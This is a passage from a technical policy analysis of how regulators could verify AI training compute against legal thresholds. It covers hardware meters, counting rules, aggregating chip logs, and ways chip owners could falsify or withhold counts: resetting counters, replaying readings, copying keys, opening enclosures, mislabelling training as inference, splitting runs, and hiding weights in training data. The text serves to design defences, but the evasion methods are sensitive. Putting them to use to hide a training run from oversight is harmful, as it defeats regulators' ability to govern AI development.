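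Very long runs are also fairly easy to classify. If utilisation is at least 20%, the bottom of the usual range for language models, the example cluster would pass 10^25 FLOP within 58 days. This lower bound is less certain than the upper limit, because a developer could physically run the chips less efficiently. But training a large model at 10% of peak would waste a great deal of money, so a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence from a developer who claimed to have done so.

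Whether a run lasting between 11.6 and 58 days exceeds the threshold depends on the share of peak that the chips achieved. A regulator might sensibly treat any run whose upper limit exceeds the threshold as covered unless the developer provides tensor-activity readings that show otherwise. The regulator could also assume that the chips worked at their peak rate during any gaps in the readings. If 1% of the readings were missing in the example, this would add at most 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

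However, the calculation must use the peak rate for the number format the developer used. The 10^15 FLOP/s in the example applies to 16-bit numbers, and 8-bit formats typically double the rate. If the regulator doesn't know which of these the developer used, the upper limit rises to 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the example cluster could reach the threshold in 5.8 days. The range is wider if the developer could use any format. For the A100, Kimpson and colleagues list peaks from 19.5 trillion operations per second for ordinary 32-bit numbers to 624 trillion for 8-bit integers.

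The upper limit also applies only to the chips and period included in the calculation, while the legal total can include work done elsewhere. Combining readings from many chips adds further difficulties.

### Which operations count

A dedicated meter could solve the problem of converting percentages into operations, but its total still might not be the figure the law requires. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define training compute in two ways. The Commission uses cumulative compute to decide whether a model has systemic risk. For other models, it counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. It uses this narrower total to help decide whether a model is general-purpose, with an indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP.

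The table compares the rules for cumulative compute with what an accurate meter would record.

| Work | Commission's rule | What a meter would record |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in different floating-point formats | Each operation counts as one | The right total, if the meter recognises the format |
| Sparse arithmetic, which skips zeros | No explicit rule | Depends on whether the meter counts skipped operations |
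| Recalculating activations to save memory | Excluded | All of the repeated work |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | Excluded if they only taught the staff something | All of the work |
| Work lost when the main run crashes | No explicit rule | All of the work |
| Generating private synthetic data | Included, even if the developer discards some of it | Inference |
| Generating public synthetic data | Excluded | Inference |
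| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | Excluded | Training |
| Training an earlier model whose weights the developer reuses | Included | Nothing, if it took place on other chips |

Counting every operation equally, whatever its number format, is simple, and Erben and colleagues argue that precision makes only a marginal difference to a model's capabilities if the number of operations is the same. But a regulator may still need to know the format to count the operations, because one tensor instruction performs many of them and the number can depend on the format. NVML has separate tensor readings for integer, double-precision and half-precision (16-bit) arithmetic, but Wassermann and colleagues list none for 8-bit floating-point numbers. If the software includes 8-bit work in another reading, a regulator who applied the 16-bit rate would record only half the operations.

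The guidelines' annex on counting doesn't mention integer arithmetic, although the American order explicitly included it. Very low precision raises a similar question. Erben and colleagues suggest that BitNet, a design that stores parameters in about one bit each, could reduce the factor of 6 in the architecture formula to 0.16. They get that figure by comparing the energy used per operation, so it measures energy savings, not a reduction in the number of operations. Under the Commission's rule, operations that use less energy still count in full.

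Some models use only part of their network for each token. A hardware meter counts their operations correctly because the chip doesn't perform the calculations for the inactive parts. NVIDIA chips also support a finer sparse pattern, in which half the parameters in each small group are zero. Erben and colleagues would count only the operations with non-zero parameters, but a meter that counted every instruction as full-sized would record twice as many. The Commission could specify which count to use with one sentence in the guidelines.

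Recomputation can cause a much larger discrepancy. The forward pass produces intermediate results, called activations, that are used again in the backward pass. Developers often discard them to save memory and calculate them again later. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter per token to the usual six, so the chip does a third more work for the same training.

Suppose accurate meters on the 10,000 chips in the example recorded a total of 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer had recalculated all the activations, only three quarters of those operations, or 7.8 × 10^24, would count, so the model would be below the threshold even though the reading was correct. To make this adjustment, the regulator would need to know how the training software was set up.

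The guidelines don't cover how to count work lost when the main run crashes and the developer repeats the steps since the last saved version of the model. It seems reasonable to exclude the lost work, since it contributed nothing to the final model. The amount is probably small. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures about every three hours reduced the efficiency of Llama 3's training by only around 1%.

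Inference can count towards training compute, depending on what the developer does with the results. Suppose a model with P parameters generates its own training data, and the developer keeps one token in ten. Generating ten tokens takes about 20P operations, while training on the one that remains takes 6P, so more than three quarters of the compute goes into generating the data. The Commission counts all of that generation compute if the data stays private but excludes it if the data is publicly accessible, even though the chips do the same work in both cases.

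Erben and colleagues had recommended not counting the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, partly so that companies making their own data would not have higher totals than those that bought it. The Commission instead followed a recital of the AI Act that names synthetic data generation as part of training. That choice seems closer to the text of the law, but it makes hardware readings harder to use because the regulator has to link particular periods of inference to a later training run.

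Workloads that share a chip are especially hard to separate. Erben and colleagues report that existing GPU utilisation readings cannot be divided between several processes running at once. If those processes use different number formats, the researchers suggest using the higher peak rate of the smallest format, which may overestimate the total. A developer could also reserve some chips for work that counts towards the training total and others for work that doesn't, though this would slow communication somewhat.

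### Reconciling the meter with the model

The architecture formula avoids several of these problems because it automatically excludes recomputed activations and lost work. But it relies on the developer's description of the training, and the developer must separately calculate any compute used to generate synthetic data.

The two methods often disagree by more than the 30% margin that the Commission allows. Erben and colleagues report that the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models with enough published information to use both methods. They recommend combining the two estimates with a harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower value. In the recomputation example, the hardware estimate is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP and the architecture estimate is 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so the harmonic mean is 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

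The average happens to fall correctly below the threshold, but it is still 14% above the amount that counts under the Commission's rules. If the difference had come from undeclared training instead, averaging would have hidden part of it. It would be better to require the developer to show, using software settings and job records, how much of the difference came from recomputation, failed work or inference.

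## Can the owner falsify or withhold the count?

The owner of a current AI chip can both falsify and withhold the count. Monfared and colleagues note that anyone with privileged access to the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even the H100 keeps no sealed log of its use. Setting aside how well telemetry detects training, Gargiulo and Kulp consider its main weakness to be the operator's control of the software that reads it. Cryptography can expose most false readings but is much less effective against missing ones, because signing a reading doesn't ensure that it is delivered.

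### Trust at each stage

Different people can interfere at each stage of a reading's route to the regulator.

| Stage | What the verifier has to trust | Who could interfere | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor or counter | It responds to the chip's real activity | Someone who opens the hardware, or a saboteur at the factory | A counter on the die, an enclosure, an outside meter for comparison |
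| Firmware | It is the approved version and has no serious flaw | An owner who finds a flaw, or a dishonest vendor | Secure boot, attestation, independent audits |
| Driver and library | They pass the value on unchanged | Anyone who administers the host computer | A signature added before the value leaves the chip |
| Monitoring program | It collects every reading on schedule | Anyone who administers the host computer | Attestation, numbered reports |
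| Operator's summary | It covers every chip | The operator's staff | Signed readings from individual chips, a chip registry |
| Verifier's own system | Its software and records are intact | A hacker or a corrupt insider | Strict access rules, separate copies of the records |

If the chip signs a value before the host computer receives it, the regulator no longer has to trust the driver, the library or the monitoring program not to change it, although any of them could still delete it.

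A tenant can tamper with far fewer of these stages than an owner can. As Rahman and Tajdari use the term, a tenant controls its own programs but not the hardware, the host's operating system or the hypervisor (the software that divides one machine among several customers). Even a training run that a tenant has disguised therefore produces genuine readings, whereas an owner can stop the readings from being collected, change them or send the regulator invented ones. This makes ordinary telemetry fairly good evidence about a cloud company's customers but very poor evidence about the company itself.

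A secure host computer would solve only part of the problem. Monfared and colleagues consider a setting in which the verifier can trust a protected area of the host but not the GPU. The host could then accurately record what the GPU reported but could not tell whether the report was correct.

### False readings

Suppose a chip's lifetime total is 2.0 × 10^21 FLOP on 1 March. The chip runs at 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s all month, so the total reaches about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP on 1 April. The owner wants the regulator to believe the chip did almost nothing in March.

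The easiest way for the owner to falsify the count is to edit the number in the report file. If the chip has signed the reading, the altered number will fail the regulator's signature check. To pass the check, the owner would have to change the value before the chip signs it, which means defeating the firmware or the sensor.

The owner could instead reset the counter on 1 March. It would then show 1.1 × 10^21 on 1 April, and a regulator who had kept the March reading would notice that the lifetime total had fallen. But the drop would be visible only if the next reading came before the new count passed the old total, which would take about 58 days at this speed. A regulator who took readings every three months would see about 3.2 × 10^21, subtract the March reading, and conclude that the chip had performed 1.2 × 10^21 operations since then, when it had performed 3.2 × 10^21. New chips are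 the most vulnerable because their totals are low. A counter that cannot go down, even after a power cut, would prevent this deception. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe another arrangement, in which the count restarts from zero with a new session number whenever the chip is switched on, so a verifier could not mistake a new count for the continuation of an old one.

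A nonce would expose an owner who sent the March reading again in April, provided the verifier could get one to the chip. That may be awkward because many leading developers want to keep their machines disconnected from outside networks, as O'Gara and colleagues note. Someone could carry the nonces in by hand. The chip could also number its reports, and the verifier would reject any number it had already received. But an owner could still have an idle chip produce several reports in one day and submit them over the following months, so the signed message would also need the time, from a clock the owner cannot change.

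A reading can also come from the wrong chip. O'Gara and colleagues describe this danger for location checks, where an owner who can copy a chip's private key to a second chip can use the second to impersonate the first. In a usage audit, the owner could pass off an idle chip's count as a busy chip's in the same way. O'Gara and colleagues recommend generating the key inside the device, so that no other copy exists, and listing the matching public key in a registry alongside the owner's name. If every chip has its own key, someone with a stolen key can falsify only one chip's count. Generating the keys outside the chips and copying them in would be riskier, because a thief who found the factory's records could falsify thousands of counts.

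An owner might also leave the key in place and move a meter that sits on a circuit board or network card from a busy chip to an idle one. Cryptographically pairing the meter with its chip would prevent this.

### No reading at all

If the owner withholds the count, the regulator doesn't have even a false reading to check. A chip that sends nothing may be idle in a storeroom, broken, disconnected from the network or busy with work that its owner wants to hide. In a voluntary scheme, the owner doesn't have to give a reason, since stopping the reports breaks no rule.

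Honest operators will also have silent chips. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's account of training Llama 3, in which confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. A regulator that treated every gap as cheating would spend most of its time investigating faults, so it has to tolerate some silence. How much it can tolerate depends on the size of the fleet. If 5% of a 10,000-chip fleet were silent, those 500 chips would need about 19 months to reach 10^25 FLOP at 40% of peak. In a fleet of 100,000, the silent 5% could do it in 58 days. The duration of the silence can help distinguish faults from cheating, because ordinary faults affect different chips at different times, whereas a hidden training run would need the same large group to stay silent for weeks.

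A regulator can't notice a missing chip unless it knows the chip exists. Ansari describes a registry that would give each advanced chip a unique identifier and track it from factory to destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for fissile material. Fewer than two dozen factories could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023, so tracking advanced chips would be more manageable than tracking most goods. Ansari thinks a registry needs engineering work but no new research. But it would start with a large gap unless owners also had to register the chips they already have.

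This is different from a register of the work that chips do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a simple register of that kind, in which data-centre operators record the size and type of each job. It concludes that an operator could probably falsify the register, for instance by entering one large job as several small ones.

Requiring regular reports would make it obvious when an owner withholds the count. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip send a frequent "all OK" signal, and that someone investigate any chip that fails to send one. They propose this mainly to identify chips that an attacker may have opened, but it would work equally well for usage reports. The rule also needs a consequence for owners who refuse to report. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that in nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can presume that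 a party that refuses to cooperate is violating the rules, and an agreement could make the refusal itself a violation.

For a compute threshold, it may be enough to assume that the chip ran at its peak rate while it sent no reports, as with any other gap in the readings. A week without reports would then add about 6 × 10^20 FLOP to the owner's total, which gives the owner a reason to fix the reporting quickly. An owner whose chip had really failed could have this amount removed by handing over the broken chip. With daily reports, a chip that fails permanently can have at most about 8.6 × 10^19 unreported operations, even if nobody can read its final count.

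**Counters that reveal gaps.** When a chip resumes reporting after a gap, its lifetime total includes the work it did in the meantime. Numbering the reports would show whether any are missing. If the regulator receives report 411 and then report 415, the chip produced three reports that never arrived. A signed count of running hours would show whether the chip had been on. A chip that returns after a month with no added hours was probably in storage, while one with 700 added hours was running nearly the whole time. Petrie and Aarne want their guarantee processor to have enough memory for months of logs, so a chip that had only lost its connection could deliver the missing reports later.

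None of this helps if the chip never reports again, so somebody eventually has to go and look.

Some cases are easy to settle by inspection. AI chips need racks, cooling and network equipment to run, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that an owner could show that chips are out of use by stacking them on a table. In a working data centre, an inspector would check a random sample of chips against the registry and look for signs of tampering. If the owner had tampered with 1,000 out of 10,000 chips, a sample of 50 would include at least one of them 99.5% of the time. If the owner had tampered with only ten, the chance would fall to about 5%, but ten chips would need almost 80 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Sampling therefore suits a rule about very large training runs.

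The obvious way for an owner to keep altered chips out of the sample is to claim that they are unavailable. Petrie and Aarne expect a company trying to escape detection to tamper with only a few devices, which it could plausibly report as "lost". An inspector should therefore choose chips from the registry, not from the racks, and count any chip the owner cannot produce as a failure.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) would give the job to an accredited auditor or to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. Cameras could cover the time between visits, but the tamper-proof models that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses are not on sale to data centres. The closest substitute the study found has a built-in security chip and digital certificates, but its documentation didn't make clear whether it also marks footage with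 the time and place. Without a trustworthy timestamp, an owner might be able to replay old video, just as it could resend an old reading.

According to Ansari, inspection is possible now, but it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The strictest form, with short-notice visits and destructive tests on hardware samples, is not yet feasible.

Inspectors can't visit a data centre they don't know about, but staff who are willing to talk may reveal it. Petrie and Aarne think the risk of whistleblowers would force a company to limit a deception to a few trusted employees. But in their own example, dozens of Volkswagen employees were involved in the modifications that let its cars pass emissions tests, so the group may not always be that small.

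### Opening the hardware

Every defence so far assumes that the chip's key is secret and its counter works. An owner who can open the hardware may be able to change that. O'Gara and colleagues define the possible protections as follows:

- *Tamper-resistant* hardware makes an attack too expensive for some of the relevant attackers, but not for all of them.
- *Tamper-evident* hardware doesn't prevent an attack, but an inspector can quickly and cheaply see that one has happened.
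- *Tamper-responsive* hardware (they write "tamper-respondent") detects an attack and reacts, for example by deleting its keys.

They reserve "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker has the ability or the budget to defeat.

Existing security features fall well short of that. Researchers have repeatedly broken trusted execution environments, as Monfared and colleagues report, and NVIDIA says its confidential computing isn't meant to withstand advanced physical attacks.

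The usual defense against physical tampering is an enclosure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a sealed case that holds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. Its walls could contain a fine mesh of conducting wire, whose electrical properties change if somebody cuts or drills through it. When the sensors detect a breach, the device erases its secrets, including the key it uses to sign readings. The chip would still work, but it could no longer produce a believable report. Optionally, the device could also disable the chip permanently by blowing many microscopic fuses. The sensors and the response mechanism are separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger them remotely.

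Sensors need power at all times, including while the chip is in a lorry or a warehouse, because an attacker could otherwise wait until the power was off. A battery can supply this power until it runs down or somebody removes it.

Deriving the key from the enclosure avoids the need for a battery. Manufacturing leaves each enclosure with slightly different electrical properties, which the device measures at startup and uses to calculate its key. Engineers call this a physically unclonable function, or PUF. The key isn't stored anywhere while the power is off. If an attacker has damaged the enclosure, the measurements change, so the device calculates a different key and can't sign valid reports or decrypt its data.

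But the measurement may take seconds, while active sensors can respond in about a thousandth of a second. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using one circuit to calculate the key at start-up and then watch for intrusion while the chip runs. Petrie and Aarne add that this kind of key is better at protecting a signature than at disabling a chip. To disable a chip, the key would have to protect something the chip needs to run, such as its firmware. A state that obtained this firmware once, perhaps from a rogue employee of the manufacturer, could run every chip it had opened.

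### Heat, repairs and false alarms

Secure enclosures have existed for decades, mostly around small processors that handle cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne reported in April 2025 that four products on the market had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for such devices. An AI chip is much harder to enclose because its heat has to escape through the same boundary that keeps attackers out, and NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts.

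The enclosure could run between the chip and its cooler, but it would then have to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. If it also surrounds the cooler, air or liquid has to pass through the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest sending air through a metal foam that leaves no straight path to the inside. A liquid-cooled design could keep its coolant in a closed loop and pass the heat to a second loop at the wall.

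A large enclosure, such as one around a whole rack, is quicker to design because it doesn't have to fit closely around a particular chip. But ideally nobody would ever open the enclosure, and the more chips it contains, the sooner one is likely to need repair. If each chip had a 5% chance of needing repair in a given year, the chance that at least one would need it that year would be 34% in an enclosure with eight chips and 98% in one with 72. An attacker who got into the larger enclosure would also reach all 72 chips at once.

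Manufacturers could include spare chips so that the rest would keep working after a few fail. Petrie and Aarne think this would be easier in NVIDIA's NVL72 racks, where the chips connect through central switches, than in Google's systems, where the chips form a grid and one failure disrupts the routes between the others.

O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a low rate of false alarms would be a problem in a large cluster. If each of 10,000 enclosures gave one false alarm every ten years, the cluster would have almost three a day. That might be tolerable if each alarm deleted a key that an inspector could replace, but if each alarm destroyed a chip, the operator would lose about 1,000 working chips a year.

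### Would a state attack thousands of chips?

Ansari argues that a government laboratory could probably physically alter a single chip, but that altering thousands one at a time would be implausibly expensive even for a state. Ansari is more worried about sabotage in the supply chain, where one hidden change could affect a whole production run. Commercial firms would mostly look for flaws in firmware or in the rules for classifying work, and such flaws also affect many chips at once.

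Petrie and Aarne are less confident. They imagine a state that has openly broken an agreement and assigns thousands of technical experts to the problem. Its success would depend on how often each attempt works, how long it takes and how much equipment is available, and they consider the cost per chip hard to estimate. To reach 10^25 FLOP in 60 days at 40% of peak, a developer needs about 4,800 chips. If a technician could alter one chip a day, a team of 100 would finish in seven weeks. But if each chip took a week on a specialised machine and the state had 20 machines, the work would take more than four and a half years, by which time the chips would be out of date.

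The short working life of AI chips also helps the defender. O'Gara and colleagues put it at around three years, so attackers would have to start again with each new generation if the designers had fixed the earlier weaknesses. However, the tools for examining and altering chips are becoming cheaper.

### What standard of security is enough?

Ansari thinks treaties should require hardware that shows evidence of tampering, as IAEA inspections do, rather than hardware that nobody can defeat. Cheating should cost a company more than complying, and a state should know that attacking its own chips would leave traces for inspectors to find.

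Petrie and Aarne accept this standard for verifying what chips have already done. They would begin development with a tamper-evident enclosure, partly because they expect industry to produce more tamper-resistant ones anyway to protect valuable models from theft. The seals and round-the-clock cameras used in nuclear monitoring could be fairly simple to adapt. Some Cold War seals could be broken, but an owner would struggle to break and restore the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing.

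Petrie and Aarne disagree with Ansari when an agreement has to guarantee what chips will do in the future. A government that had openly left a treaty would still have the chips, whatever the seals showed. For that case, they want an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before an attacker can get past the controls.

Ansari's standard seems sufficient for counting operations, because a count only describes past use. If an inspector finds that somebody has opened 200 chips, the regulator can discard those chips' readings since the last visit and assume they ran at peak the whole time. Over 90 days, that would add at most 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP to the owner's total. An EU regulator could accept this even if it learned of the tampering late, since it could still fine the company and restrict the model.

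Late detection matters more under a treaty that forbids certain training runs. With 4,000 altered chips, a state could perform up to 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in the same 90 days, so it could finish training a forbidden model before the next inspection. The inspection would produce sound evidence, but too late to prevent the run. Either the interval between inspections would have to be shorter than the shortest run inspectors wanted to stop, or the chips would need the disabling response.

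That response is not yet reliable against the opponents it is meant to stop. Petrie and Aarne believe a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today.

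## Can counts from many chips be added up?

The total count from a data centre's chips does not show how much computation went into any one model, even if every meter is accurate and nobody has tampered with it. The EU's threshold applies to a model, while each meter counts everything its chip does. Suppose 10,000 chips run at 40% of their peak rate for 60 days, and their counts add up to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The chips may have trained one model that is well over the threshold or four models that are each below it, or they may have spent most of the time serving customers.

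### One total, many possible models

Petrie and Aarne describe two ways a developer could exploit this. A developer with its own data centre could claim that 80% of its computing was inference and 20% was training, when the whole facility was training one model. In the example, this would reduce the declared training compute to 4 × 10^24 FLOP, even though every chip's count would still be correct. The developer could also describe one long training run as several unrelated runs, when each later run started from the weights the previous one produced.

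A cloud company could sometimes detect the false 80/20 split by monitoring which machines are connected. This helps less with consecutive runs, because the same machines would exchange data the same way whether or not the runs were related.

Honest developers also have to decide which work belongs to which model. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) give the example of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. They report that DeepSeek partly distilled its V3 model from another of its models, R1, but that V3's widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the cost of training R1. They want developers to count and itemise all the work that contributed to the final system, though they accept that some research will always be hard to assign to one model.

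This problem has grown since the EU drafted the AI Act. At that time, pre-training (the long initial run on general data) made up 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now rely much more on distillation, synthetic data and later training for reasoning.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) counts a computation as part of the work behind a model if changing its result could have changed the output. Applying this test to each computation's inputs produces a "compute causal graph", which runs back through training and data preparation. The tracing stops where a person made a significant change to the input.

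### Sending the count with the data

Petrie and Aarne propose a way for chips to do much of this tracing automatically. The interlock that controls what enters and leaves each chip would keep a log of how many operations every chip in the cluster could have contributed to the data on its own chip:

1. The operator switches each chip off, long enough for its memory to lose its contents, and then on again.
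2. The interlock creates a new session identity for the chip and sets the FLOP count for that session to zero.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock puts its whole log in front of the data.
4. The receiving interlock adds any sources that are missing from its own log. If a source is in both logs, it keeps the higher count.
5. When data leaves the cluster, for example as a finished model, the interlock can attach a signed certificate containing the log.

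The sum of the counts in the certificate is the number of operations that could have influenced the data.

A single running total would be simpler, but it would count some work twice. In Petrie and Aarne's example, chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B. B performs 1,000 more and sends its result back.

| Event | Separate count for each chip | Single running total |
|---|---|---|
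| A performs 2,000 operations | A's log: A 2,000 | A's total: 2,000 |
| B receives A's result and performs 1,000 operations | B's log: A 2,000, B 1,000 | B's total: 3,000 |
| A receives B's result | A's log: A 2,000, B 1,000 | A's total: 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 |

The correct total is 3,000. Keeping the higher count works because a chip's count can only rise during a session, so the higher count already includes the lower one. If A now performs another 500 operations, its log will add up to 3,500 while B's still adds up to 3,000. Both totals are correct because A's latest work has not yet influenced anything on B.

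The certificate needs the separate counts for the same reason, to prevent double counting. If A and B each export half of a model with a log totalling 3,000, a verifier can see from the separate counts that the sources are the same and avoid adding the two totals.

### How large the log would be

Each chip's entry needs 16 bytes for the session identity and 12 bytes for the count. One more bit shows whether the source is a chip or outside data. For a million chips, the log would take up

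1,000,000 × (16 + 12 + 1/8) bytes ≈ 28 million bytes

or 28 MB, which Petrie and Aarne round to 30 MB. They consider this insignificant because chips typically exchange gigabytes of data. But that depends on the size of each message, since every message carries the whole log. If chips sent data in 30 MB pieces, a log of that size would double the traffic. For a cluster the size of Meta's, with 16,384 chips, the log would be less than half a megabyte. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that some chips could summarise the counts of a group.

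Restarts would make the log longer, because a restarted chip gets a new session identity and its old entry has to stay as a record of work that contributed to the model. If each of the 466 interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training had restarted one eight-GPU machine, the log would have gained about 3,700 entries, or 0.1 MB. If each had restarted the whole cluster, it would have gained 7.6 million entries, or more than 200 MB.

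### Overcounting and undercounting

The log includes all computation that could have influenced a result, which may be much more than the computation that did. Suppose 10,000 chips serve customers for a week at 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s and then start training a model without a restart. The model's log would begin at 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, almost a quarter of the EU's threshold. To avoid such overcounting, operators would have to restart their chips between jobs and keep unrelated jobs from exchanging data.

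For a distilled model, the log could include the computation used to train the teacher as well as the computation used to generate its outputs. This would close the loophole that Casper and colleagues describe, but the total might include computation that the law excludes.

Petrie and Aarne also acknowledge that the log may undercount, because a chip that never sends its results never passes on its log. For example, 100 chips might each write and check a solution to a maths problem, and only the ten that succeed might send their answers to the training cluster. The log would then include only those ten chips, although the Commission may count the work of all 100.

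The log at the front of a long transmission may be out of date by the end, because a chip may begin sending a result before it has finished calculating it. Petrie and Aarne would have the interlock add an allowance for operations during the transmission, and stop sending if the chip exceeded it. New data would wait in the interlock until the transmission ended. The allowance would cause a fixed error, which would not build up because receiving chips keep the highest count instead of adding the counts together.

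### Earlier work hidden in outside data

Training data and customers' prompts enter the cluster without a log. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that harmless-looking data could contain a model's weights in coded form. A developer could then continue an earlier training run while the log restarted from zero. Petrie and Aarne propose auditing outside data or delaying it.

For an audit, the interlock would calculate a digital fingerprint of the incoming data and log it with the amount of data. An auditor would inspect the same data, perhaps by tracing random samples to their sources, and sign a statement that people had produced it. The verifier would then check that the logged fingerprint matched that of the audited data.

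Random sampling could work well against crude attempts to hide model weights in training data. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 GB. Its 15.6 trillion training tokens would take up about 62 TB at four bytes each. If someone inserted the weights directly into a dataset of that size, they would make up about 1.3% of it, and 300 random samples would include some of them about 98% of the time. Weights encoded in the wording of ordinary sentences would be much harder to recognise. Distillation would be even harder to detect, because text written by an earlier model carries some of the benefit of that model's training without containing any hidden weights.

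Petrie and Aarne would let small amounts of data in without an explanation, as long as the log recorded how much. At 1 GB a day, bringing in 810 GB of weights would take more than two years. Storing each parameter in four bits would shorten that to about 200 days, so the allowance would have to account for compression.

For a delay, the auditor would only confirm that they had received the data's fingerprint a certain time earlier, without inspecting the data itself. A public blockchain, a shared record whose past entries are very hard to change, could do the same job. If the fingerprint is three months old, the data cannot contain the results of a run that finished last week.

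### Do delays prevent a larger run?

Petrie and Aarne imagine chips that stop once a workload reaches 10^26 FLOP, with a three-month delay before the workload's weights can be used in a new one. Reaching 10^27 FLOP would then take ten workloads, with nine restarts and 27 months of waiting between them. Petrie and Aarne instead calculate ten restarts and at least 30 months, which counts one restart too many.

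The estimate of at least 30 months is still reasonable when the duration of the runs is included. A cluster of 100,000 chips running at 40% of peak takes about 29 days to perform 10^26 FLOP. Ten such runs would add about nine and a half months, bringing the total to more than 36 months. To finish in under 30 months, a developer would have to complete each run in about nine days, which would require more than 300,000 chips.

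The delay would do less to prevent a smaller violation. Reaching 2 × 10^26 FLOP involves only one gap, so the developer would have to wait three months and could use the chips to train other models in the meantime.

Petrie and Aarne think that delaying data between clusters by even a few seconds might be enough to stop a developer from combining simultaneous runs on separate clusters. That may work for ordinary training, in which chips exchange results constantly. But *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that the machines used to train INTELLECT-1 over the internet synchronised only once every 38 minutes. An extra five seconds each time would have made the training about 0.2% longer. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, also finds that transmission delays barely affect such methods, although the largest published run of this kind,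 at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, was about a twentieth of the EU's threshold. Auditing the data that passes between clusters therefore looks more promising than delaying it by a few seconds.

### What existing records can show

Without the distributed log, a regulator would have to work out which operations belong together from records that operators can already collect.

**Cluster records** show which chips an operator assigned to each job. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how to use them for "compute accounting", in which a verifier checks the operator's declared jobs, adds up the computing those jobs used, and compares the total with what the chips could have done. If the operator in the example could show that 9,500 of its 10,000 chips had only served customers, the other 500 could have performed at most 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 60 days. The regulator could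 then rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP in that period without knowing what those chips had done.

This would expose the false claim that 80% of the chips were doing inference, provided the verifier could check it. A current probe like Kimpson's might help, but it would not identify which model the chips were running. Compute accounting is also less useful when the operator admits to several training runs and the dispute is whether they were really a single run.

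Network traffic can help show which machines trained together. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) measured the traffic between two machines, each with two A100s. It averaged about 1 GB a second during training and about 10 kilobytes a second during inference, roughly 100,000 times less. When the machines synchronised only once every 500 training steps, total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the bursts were still clearly distinguishable from inference traffic.

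The gap may be smaller in real data centres, which use many more chips and divide work in more complex ways. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also warn that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, is mostly inference and may not produce the same pattern. Their monitor ran entirely in software, so the machines' owner could easily falsify its readings. It is also impossible to tell two models apart from traffic volumes alone, or to establish that a run in May started from weights saved in April.

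Monitoring the connection to the data centre's storage could provide that link. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* describes one option, a device on this connection that observes which weights the chips load and save. The device would keep fingerprints of the data, and the operator would keep the data itself in case the verifier asked for it. If the weights loaded at the start of one run had the same fingerprint as those saved at the end of another, the verifier would know that the runs were connected. However, changing even one number in the file would change the fingerprint, so the absence of a match would prove little unless the verifier also examined the weights.

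*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* places its device at the edge of the data centre instead. The device would help trace a model moved between sites, but it could not detect weights passed between two runs inside the same building.

### Runs split across cloud providers

**Provider reports** can help when a developer rents its chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* says a cloud company can fairly easily detect a run split between its own data centres, because it has the records for all of them. If the developer uses several cloud companies, those companies would have to combine their records without revealing customers' secrets or breaking competition law.

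Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that shared records would be enough to detect most split runs. "Structuring" comes from finance, where it means dividing a large payment to avoid a reporting rule. In their proposal, each provider checks a job's total operations, its operations per second and the bandwidth between its machines against set limits. A job that exceeds all three limits counts as training, and one that exceeds one or two counts as potential training. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, they suggest a limit of 10^24 per job, because a developer might divide a run into many parts.

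The next step is to add up each customer's flagged jobs across all providers. Jobs that ran one after another go into one sum, as do jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged enough data. If a sum passes the legal threshold, or the combined rate is high enough to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, someone inspects the customer's work.

Seferis and Fist point out that a customer can add fake activity to a job but cannot remove the operations that training requires. Rahman and Tajdari object that the method relies on each provider's ability to classify its own workloads. This seems less of a problem for large jobs, since the number of operations alone is enough to flag them. But the method would also flag many honest customers. For example, a company that trained ten unrelated models at 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP each would have a combined total of 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold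 even though each model is below it. The method is therefore a way to choose which customers to inspect, and the inspector would still have to find out which operations went into which model.

Seferis and Fist support their method with argument and have not tested it on real workloads. They assume that:

- fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training
- these companies record the necessary measurements
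- they verify their customers' identities
- they report large jobs to each other or to a regulator
- developers want to finish a model within about 18 months

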